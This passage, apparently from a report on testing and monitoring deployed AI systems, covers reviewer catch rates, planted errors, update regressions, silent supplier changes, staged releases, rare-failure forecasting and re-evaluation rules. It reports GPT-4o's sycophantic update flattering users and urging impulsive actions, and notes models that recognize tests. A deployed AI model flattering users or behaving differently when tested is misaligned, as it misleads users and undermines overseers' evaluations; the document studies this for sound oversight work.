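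The number of blocked payments is also a poor guide to how well the clerk catches errors, because it falls both when the clerk misses more of them and when the agent makes fewer. Suppose the refund agent attempts 30 wrong payments in 10,000 requests. If the clerk's catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, the clerk blocks 15 instead of 27 and lets 15 through instead of 3.

Experiments suggest that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. They often missed the defects but felt highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in records of an agent's steps.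 A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks. One exception is *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), which studied a company's system for reviewing AI-made video ads. Two reviewers checked 60 ads without seeing the AI judges' warnings, and one became less attentive. When the warnings were visible, that reviewer marked 59% of scenes as faulty, close to the 64% that colleagues marked on the same ads.

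The warnings may also have made reviewers too trusting. Reviewers accepted 75% of the warnings about products, but only 46% of such warnings matched labels made without the AI's help. If both figures describe similar warnings and the labels are right, reviewers accepted more than half of the false ones. The labels could be wrong, though, because an inattentive reviewer working without the AI would miss real faults. Testing reviewers on known errors would avoid that uncertainty.

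*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawyer who filed a document that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that an appeals court later threw out. This shows that two qualified reviewers can both miss an error, but not how often they do.

The shop can measure its clerks' catch rate by adding known errors to their queue. Each planted error should resemble a real case, and a separate program should block the payment if a clerk approves it. If clerks catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%, so the shop should combine several weeks of results before judging the rate. Clerks should know that the shop plants errors but not when or how often.

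Planting many errors can distort the result, because reviewers may look harder when they expect to find something. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar effect in an AI reviewer that could look up figures in company accounts. The reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, depending on whether the error rate and costs given in its prompt made checking worthwhile. The study provides no direct evidence about people, but an operator that uses an AI reviewer should test it with its normal working prompt. Testing is also harder when a model can recognize that it is being tested.

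### What testing costs

Some tests take the safeguard out of service. If a test takes s days, the share of time lost to failures and testing together is about:

λT/2 + s/T

The total is lowest when T = √(2s/λ). For a two-hour test of a filter that fails once in 400 days, the best interval is about 8 days, with 2.0% of time lost. Monthly tests would lose 4.0%, and daily tests 8.5%. The shop can avoid most of this loss by sending test messages through the filter while it is running or by closing the agent to customers during the test.

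A test can also leave the safeguard switched off. If this happens after one test in 100 and lasts until the next test, the safeguard is off for an additional 1% of the time, however often the shop tests. Each test should therefore end with a forbidden request to check that the restored safeguard blocks it. Any test setting that disables a safeguard should also expire automatically.

Running a model with its safeguards off can harm outsiders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that OpenAI linked the break-in at Hugging Face to its own internal cybersecurity evaluations, which it had run with reduced safeguards. Those evaluations measured what models could do, not whether a safeguard worked, but a failure-finding test that disables a safeguard carries the same danger. The shop should run such a test only in a copy with no access to real payments, customer accounts or the internet, and should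 confirm that isolation first.

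## Retesting after an update or other change

Safeguards need scheduled tests because they can fail silently on any day. The date of an update is known, so operators can concentrate testing around it if AI systems tend to fail soon after a change, as the equipment on curve F did.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are among the few AI products whose release and failure dates are both public. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the agency's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

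The 43% does not show that risk falls with age. Suppose 900 devices each have a 2% chance of recall every year, and the FDA cleared 600 of them one year ago and 300 five years ago. Manufacturers would recall about 18 devices within a year of clearance and about 23 later. About 44% of recalls would come in the first year, even though the risk never changed, because most of the devices are new.

Lee and colleagues also report the share of devices that reached each age without a recall, with an allowance for how long they could observe each device. Those figures do give a hazard:

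| Time since clearance | Not yet recalled at the end | Hazard of a first recall, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Years 2–3 | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4–5 | 91.8% | 0.9% |

This decline looks like early-life failure, but it would also appear if some products were permanently worse and manufacturers recalled those first. Each "device" is a product that may have one unit in use or thousands, so the table does not give a hazard per unit or per patient. If hospitals adopt a product gradually, the first-year risk per use is higher than the table suggests. The recall date is when the manufacturer acted, which may be long after the fault began.

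In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found less sign of early-life failure. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the study, after a median of 458 days. The researchers fitted a Weibull model that adjusted for each device's characteristics and reported problems. For a typical device with no reported problem and no clinical study, the estimated chance of recall was 0.42% by day 30, 1.23% by day 90 and 4.91% by day 365. These chances grow almost in proportion to time, which implies a nearly constant hazard. However, the adjustment may have removed a decline in the hazard that came from differences between products, and a single Weibull curve cannot show a short early peak followed by a constant hazard.

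Both studies link recalls to missing clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 4.7. In Ren and colleagues' study, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjustment, the clearest remaining association was for devices whose records did not say whether a study existed. Their hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

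Untested products plausibly reach users with more undiscovered faults, but the recall data are a rough guide to AI failures. Manufacturers recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware and 2% of those that were software alone. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm the numbers in the study by Lee and colleagues. That study also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it provides little evidence about failures after an update.

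### Updates that passed their tests

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

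The update did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and about five in total to reverse the update completely.

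The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 lasted longer in two of the three cases:

| Change to Claude Code | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company judged the trade worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and later said they preferred the higher default. Anthropic had measured the loss correctly but misjudged how much it mattered.

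The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had acted. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff trials all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

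The third change was a prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and keep most final answers under 100 words. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

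These cases show that updates can introduce failures, but not how often. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if only one of the five introduced a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 70% of updates.

These cases also differ from curve F, where the failure rate falls as weak units drop out. A fault in an AI update usually keeps affecting the same kinds of request, so the failure rate stays raised until someone detects the fault and rolls back the update.

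### How a better average can hide broken cases

An update raises the average score whenever it fixes more cases than it breaks. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted the answers that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. The models they tested were small by current standards and open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

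| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | General knowledge | +8.2 points | 274 of 999 (27%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Harder mathematics | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Programming | +18.3 points | 17 of 67 (25%) |

On the 3,000 general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 correctly answered about 520 that Qwen2 had got wrong and failed 274 that Qwen2 had got right, for a net gain of 246 questions, or 8.2 percentage points. A customer whose work resembled those 274 questions would have seen only a decline.

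Some of these breakages are probably due to chance. Qwen2 answered only a third of the general knowledge questions correctly, so some of its right answers were guesses that a successor might not repeat. An operator can measure this effect by running the old version twice on the same cases and counting how many results differ.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. No signal worked best for every task and model pair. In three trials, they used signals that compared the two versions to pick the riskiest 10% of requests, and sent those back to the old model. This repaired 27% to 31% of the broken answers but raised overall accuracy in only one trial, because it also discarded correct answers from the new model. The operator therefore still has to test the update on its own cases.

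Coding agents cause a similar problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests to change the same program. In 44% of chains that failed, the first failure was a regression, meaning the agent met the new request but broke something that had worked. Of the 1,251 places where an edit broke an existing test, 1,111 involved a feature that the agent had built for an earlier request. A shop that lets a coding agent maintain its refund software should therefore keep the tests from every past request and run them after each edit.

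### What should trigger a retest

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system applies only to the configuration that the operator tested. After a change, the operator should document it and retest whatever it may affect. For the refund agent, the triggers might be:

| Change | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | Everything, including the baselines of monitors |
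| System prompt | The shop adds a line about tone | Everything, because one line can affect any answer |
| Tools | The payment tool returns errors in a new format | Requests that use the tool, including timeouts |
| Retrieval data | The shop loads a new returns policy | Policy questions, and whether old rules still appear |
| Permissions | The refund limit rises from $200 to $500 | Large refunds and attempts to split a payment |
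| Safeguards | The shop updates its misuse filter | Known scams and honest requests, by every route |
| User group | The shop opens the agent to Spanish speakers | New cases written for that group |
| Silent supplier change | A probe raises an alarm | The fixed test cases first, then everything if scores have moved |

When a system gains a new group of users, it needs new test cases because the old ones cover only the conditions it was used in before. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions or skills also needs retesting when it does so. Pan and colleagues recommend that operators treat each change the agent keeps as a new version and have a person confirm the important changes.

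A supplier's release does not appear in the customer's change records, so it can easily go unreviewed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its supplier changes the model, discarding the monitor's old baseline, and reinstating the agent only after it passes new tests. Suspension makes sense if an untested agent could do serious harm. When the risk is lower, the customer can ask for a fixed model version and keep using that version while testing the new one.

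*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) likewise recommends fixing the model version and logging it with every decision, but warns that cloud models may change without notice even when the supplier gives them version numbers.

### Detecting a supplier's silent changes

Suppliers may change a model's weights, compress it to save money, alter its system prompt or move it to different hardware or software. A customer can detect many of these changes by regularly sending the same test prompt and comparing the replies.

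Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested models very cheaply by sending the letter "x" and requesting a single token, which is a word or part of one. Some suppliers also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how likely the model was to choose each one. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests in each of two periods and measures the difference between the averages.

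A program tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce by pooling the replies and repeatedly splitting them into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the original two, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. The AUC here is the chance that an altered model produces a larger gap than an unaltered one.

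| Probe | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of the one-token probe is its low cost. It was also more sensitive, reliably detecting the removal of about one weight in 1,000. The algebra questions reliably detected a change only when one weight in 16 was removed, and the longer answers only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that makes much smaller changes to a model.

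The team then checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers serve models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Fireworks had 2.2 a year per endpoint and OpenAI had none. Nobody confirmed the individual changes. Two suppliers declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The team set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so it may have missed small changes.

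Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. For the others, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts and adds up evidence over time, as CUSUM does. Another method it describes, B3IT, looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because even a small change to the model can alter which answer is more likely.

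The refund shop could build a simple version itself. If a supplier's change alters the replies to 2% of possible prompts, a daily set of 100 varied prompts has an 87% chance of producing at least one altered reply. The shop first has to learn how often replies differ when nothing has changed.

A probe cannot show whether a change made the refund agent worse, so the shop should run its own test cases whenever the probe raises an alarm. The probe can also miss a change that affects only long answers, or one that the supplier hides by recognizing the probe.

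### Testing and releasing a change

Before the shop changes anything, it should record the current configuration, including the retrieval data and safeguards as well as the versions already in its log. It needs this record to compare versions and to return to the old one. Where possible, it should make one change at a time. The Claude Code changes affected different users on different dates, which made the cause hard to find. If the shop releases several changes together, it has to test the combination, because OpenAI found that individually helpful changes can do harm when combined.

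The shop then chooses tests from the trigger table and adds a test for every past failure that the change might bring back. An agent's past failures are hard to reproduce because the model may answer differently and the order records have since changed. *Chronicle* (2026) solves part of this problem by recording every model reply and tool result. To test a repair for double payments, the shop could play back the recorded timeout while the new payment code runs, then check that only one payment goes out. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, such tests flagged every unrepaired version and accepted the repaired ones.

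If the recording also supplies the old model's replies, the test checks the surrounding code but not a new model. After a model update, the shop has to let the new model answer and run each case several times. It should judge each run by what the agent did, such as whether it paid the right amount, because correct replies can be worded differently.

The old and new versions should be tested on the same cases. Suppose the old agent handles 1,880 of 2,000 past requests correctly and the new one 1,900, a gain of one percentage point. If the two sets of requests were different, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. With the same requests, the shop can count the cases that only one version handled correctly. In this example, the update fixed 50 cases and broke 30. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

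The shop should still read the 30 broken cases. If 12 of them are gift orders, the update may have a fault with gift orders that doesn't show in the average. *CASPER* (2026) supports comparing groups of similar cases, because a single changed answer may be noise and an overall score is too coarse. The shop should also reject an update that fixes 50 delayed replies but breaks one check on bank accounts, whatever the average score.

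An update that passes can go to a small share of customers while the rest stay on the old version. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and normally makes 3 wrong payments per 1,000 requests. It sends 5% of requests to the new version for four days, audits all 2,000 of those requests, and rolls back if it finds 12 or more wrong payments.

| True rate with the new version | Expected wrong payments | Chance of rollback |
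|---|---|---|
| 3 per 1,000 (no change) | 6 | 2% |
| 6 per 1,000 | 12 | 54% |
| 9 per 1,000 | 18 | 95% |

If the rate has tripled, the trial causes about 18 wrong payments, compared with 360 for a full release over the same four days. To detect a doubling reliably, the shop needs a longer trial or a larger share of requests. It should set the rule before the trial begins, so that nobody can explain away a bad result. It should also roll back immediately after a single critical failure.

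Releasing an update to a small group first protects other customers only if someone checks for the relevant failures. OpenAI released its update this way, but it measured whether those users liked the answers, and a flattering model can do well on that measure.

The trial also has to include the conditions in which a fault would appear. A trial of short, continuous sessions would have missed the Claude Code bug, which appeared only after an hour's break. The refund agent's trial should include weekends, returning customers and the monthly change of promotions.

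After the full release, the shop should watch closely for a stated period. A week would have covered the OpenAI update and the shorter-answer instruction, but the other two Claude Code faults lasted 15 and 34 days. Anthropic now plans longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual releases for changes that could reduce Claude Code's intelligence. The shop should also keep watching after a repair. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log for its 2025 faults, reports that by September 12 engineers had deployed fixes for all the causes they had identified, and that they kept the incident open for another five days.

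### What a test without failures can show

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
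| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure. If the 3,000 trials are 30 rewordings of each of 100 requests, they provide much less information than 3,000 different requests would.

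If the shop finds one failure in 3,000 trials, repairs it and reruns the same cases without a failure, it still cannot claim an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, because it designed the repair to pass those cases. It needs 3,000 new ones. A staged release can supply them. If the system receives a million requests a day, sending 1% of them to the repaired version provides 10,000 new cases a day, although somebody still has to check the results.

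### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Few operators can grade three million trials, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer. This reveals risks that a single attempt would almost always miss, such as a request that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

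They then looked at how the most dangerous request in a sample gets worse as the sample grows. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1-in-10^6 chance of a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it will fall by a third again with each tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Forecast chance for the worst request |
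|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest-risk requests in the test. They tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

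The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal curve. An operator could use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but it is too uncertain to prove that a release is safe.

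The method also bases its whole forecast on ten requests, so a different test sample could change it considerably. It depends on the test requests coming from the same source as real ones, and the main experiments assumed that attackers do not learn from their failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that a shift in use, including deliberate attacks, can make rare failures much more common.

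Newer methods try to estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events* breaks one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. If 1% of answers reach a first warning level, 1% of those reach a second and 1% of those become failures, the overall failure rate is one in a million, but each step is common enough to measure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead takes more samples from half-written answers that seem to be heading toward a failure. Both methods need a way to recognize that an answer is getting closer to failure, so neither helps with failures that nobody has thought to define.

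### The FDA's plans for future changes

The FDA lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop, test and release each one, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make those updates without a new submission, provided they pass the agreed tests. A significant change outside the plan still needs its own review. The agency finalized guidance at the end of 2024 that TechTarget describes as non-binding recommendations to simplify approval.

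Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated model finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set, performs no worse for any age group and raises no more false alarms than the old version. The company must set these limits before it sees the new model's results, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing update.

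The plan applies only to changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital starts using the software on children or buys a different scanner, the risk can change without an update. Someone therefore has to monitor how hospitals use the device and how well it performs. For devices with little evidence behind them, Lee and colleagues also suggest a clearance that expires unless the manufacturer supplies data confirming that the device works.

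## Scheduled re-evaluation compared with monitoring and change-triggered retests

A change-triggered retest happens only if somebody knows about the change, and a monitor helps only if the failure affects a signal that somebody chose to watch. Scheduled re-evaluation repeats an evaluation at fixed calendar intervals, so it doesn't depend on knowing about a change or watching the right signal. Many AI rules and company frameworks include a fixed interval, but it often applies to reviewing a document rather than retesting a model.

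### What current rules require

The companies that train the most capable models publish frameworks for assessing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reports on the risks of all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties most new assessments to gains in a model's abilities.

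SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An amendment postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

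US banks have long used statistical models to approve loans and detect fraud. One of their regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), told them to review each model at least once a year. In April 2026, three agencies replaced that advice with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which does not set a review interval.

| Rule or framework | What triggers a new evaluation | Fixed interval | Who does it | What it covers |
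|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risk | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Company staff; outside reviewers in some cases | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
| OpenAI | Reason to think an earlier risk judgment no longer holds | Decision every six months on whether to update a model's report | Company staff, sometimes with outside experts | Its most capable models |
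| Google | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain in ability | None for retesting | Company staff, with outside experts as needed | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment |
| EU code of practice | Reason to think an earlier risk judgment no longer holds | Updated report every six months, with exemptions | The developer | The most capable general-purpose models |
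| EU AI Act | Substantial modification of a high-risk system | None for retesting; the provider collects performance data throughout the system's life | The provider, sometimes with an outside body | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Yearly review of the framework | The developer | Catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, which calls for a report | 72 hours to report | The developer | Incidents and the published framework |
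| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar | Yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor | Large frontier developers |
| Bank guidance, 2011 (OCC) | Material change to a model | Yearly review; full validation at a fixed interval the bank chose | People with no stake in the result | Every model |
| Bank guidance, 2026 (Federal Reserve) | Depends on the model's purpose, method, changes and data | None | The bank or outside experts | Statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic |

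Before the 2026 revision, OCC (2025) had already told smaller community banks, in October 2025, that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The 2026 version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies cannot enforce it. If such a bank ran the refund agent, the guidance would apply to the small model that predicts eligibility but not to the agent itself. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the revision, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A separate OCC framework for bank examiners (2026) covers AI agents and includes sections on performance monitoring and testing.

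### Reviewing a document and retesting a system

Under the OCC's 2011 guidance, a bank could complete its yearly review without running its model on any new cases, because the review could "simply affirm previous validation work." Several of the yearly duties in force today also focus on policies and procedures rather than new tests. Google reviews its framework at least once a year to decide whether it is still suitable and whether staff have followed it. OpenAI assesses its framework every 12 months. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not to judge the results. Illinois's yearly audit of a company does not in itself require retesting its models, though an auditor might ask for new tests.

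A document review can still find problems that repeated testing would miss. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had no release test for sycophancy. Running the existing tests every week would not have filled that gap, but a reviewer who compared the lists of tests and known risks might have noticed it.

Anthropic's Risk Reports fall between a document review and a retest. Each must give evaluation results for every model it covers, explain any noteworthy change in safeguards since the last report, and describe the company's models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. But the policy does not require new evaluations for each report, so a model released a year ago could appear with its original scores. Anthropic also expects to analyze similar models together. The policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the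 company, requests it. It also requires outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

In its six-monthly decision, OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. Applying the first of these exemptions requires knowing whether capabilities have changed. OpenAI may run "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects a change in risk, but it does not promise to run them every six months. If its staff assume that unchanged weights mean unchanged capabilities, they could skip a scheduled test in the case where it is most useful.

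Google's process, like the FDA's change control plans, starts with a change to the model. After each round of further training, staff compare the new version's size, origins and general benchmark scores with those of the last fully assessed version. They may also run short versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. If the new version has improved enough to undermine the earlier risk judgment, they repeat the full assessment.

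Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one is better than comparing it with its immediate predecessor. Suppose a gain of more than 5 points triggers a new assessment and every update adds 2 points. Comparing each version with its predecessor would never trigger an assessment, even after ten updates had added 20 points. Comparing it with the last fully assessed version would trigger one at the third update, when the total gain reaches 6 points.

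### What a schedule can catch

Some failures, such as the missing bioweapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, give no sign and follow no recorded change. A full test every six months would have found that problem by November 2025 if it had included those platforms. Scheduled tests also limit how long an operator can miss a supplier's unannounced update.

A deadline also makes delay visible. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had once completed its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. If it had only promised to test "as appropriate," nobody could have measured the delay. A fixed date at least settles in advance whether to test. Triggers often depend on a company's own judgment that a model is significantly more capable or that its risks have materially changed, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason to set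 a high threshold.

The 2011 bank guidance adds a reason to test when business is going well. The OCC warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good economic times, and that the people who use a model rarely challenge results that benefit them. If a loan model approves too many weak borrowers, the loan officers get more business and the borrowers get their money, so neither group complains until the economy weakens and the borrowers stop paying. A yearly comparison with another model might reveal the problem sooner.

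### New abilities from unchanged weights

A test measures what a model can do with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the testers gave it. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. If somebody later finds a better elicitation method, a dangerous ability can appear without any update to the model.

Several experiments measured such gains. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added a sentence asking the model to think step by step. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave a model a program for searching, editing and running code, instead of asking it to write a repair from a few retrieved files. Dubey's feedback on failed checks is another example.

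| Fixed model | What changed around it | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model from 2022 | One sentence in the prompt | Arithmetic word problems | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Tools for working on code | Real software problems | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| Agent in Dubey's tests | Feedback on failed checks | Tasks completed | 52% | 73% |

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many such methods by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. For most methods the estimate was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty times.

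Users who can recognize the right answer can also get much more from a model through repeated attempts than a single-attempt test would suggest. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods, such as picking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason first, but it judged the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

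Some of these figures support a schedule better than others. The prompt to think step by step would have worked on the day of release, so a more thorough first test could have found that gain. Many newer models also reason step by step without being asked. The coding tools are better evidence. Yang and colleagues published them about six months after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, so no test at release could have used them. All three examples come from ordinary tasks, and a gain in coding or arithmetic does not show how much a dangerous ability would grow.

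Whether an organization needs such retests depends on whether it controls the tools. A developer that sells access to a model cannot see most of the programs its customers build around it, so it has no change record to act on and has to check periodically. The refund shop chooses its agent's prompt and tools, and the agent gains no new abilities unless the shop or its supplier changes something. But the shop is vulnerable to swindlers, who can find new ways to trick an unchanged agent. It should add their methods to its tests whenever it learns of them, and look for new ones on a schedule.

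### Where the intervals come from

NIST's workshops left open how often to monitor, and the published intervals do not answer the question. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter deadline led to rushed, lower-quality elicitation. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns the testers' workload rather than how quickly a model's abilities grow or how often faults appear. The bank regulators also gave no failure data for dropping the yearly review. They cited supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modeling, so their decision is weak evidence that the yearly review was useless.

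Many known faults were also much shorter than six months. If a scheduled test can fall on any day with equal probability, the chance that it falls within a fault is the fault's length divided by the interval:

| Fault | Days in use | Chance that a six-monthly test falls within it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 34 | 19% |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 15 | 8% |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | About 5 | 3% |
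| Claude Code: shorter answers | 4 | 2% |

Even then, the test would have to cover the right problem. These faults ended early because users complained or staff noticed, so the table is biased toward visible failures. It provides little evidence about hidden failures, which last longer and give a scheduled test more time to find them.

How often an operator can run a test also depends on the resources it takes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* argues that more frequent deployments require evaluations that can scale. Automated tests make it practical to retest after every update, while studies with human experts may be possible only a few times a year. An operator can therefore set different intervals for different tests.

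### When a model recognizes the test

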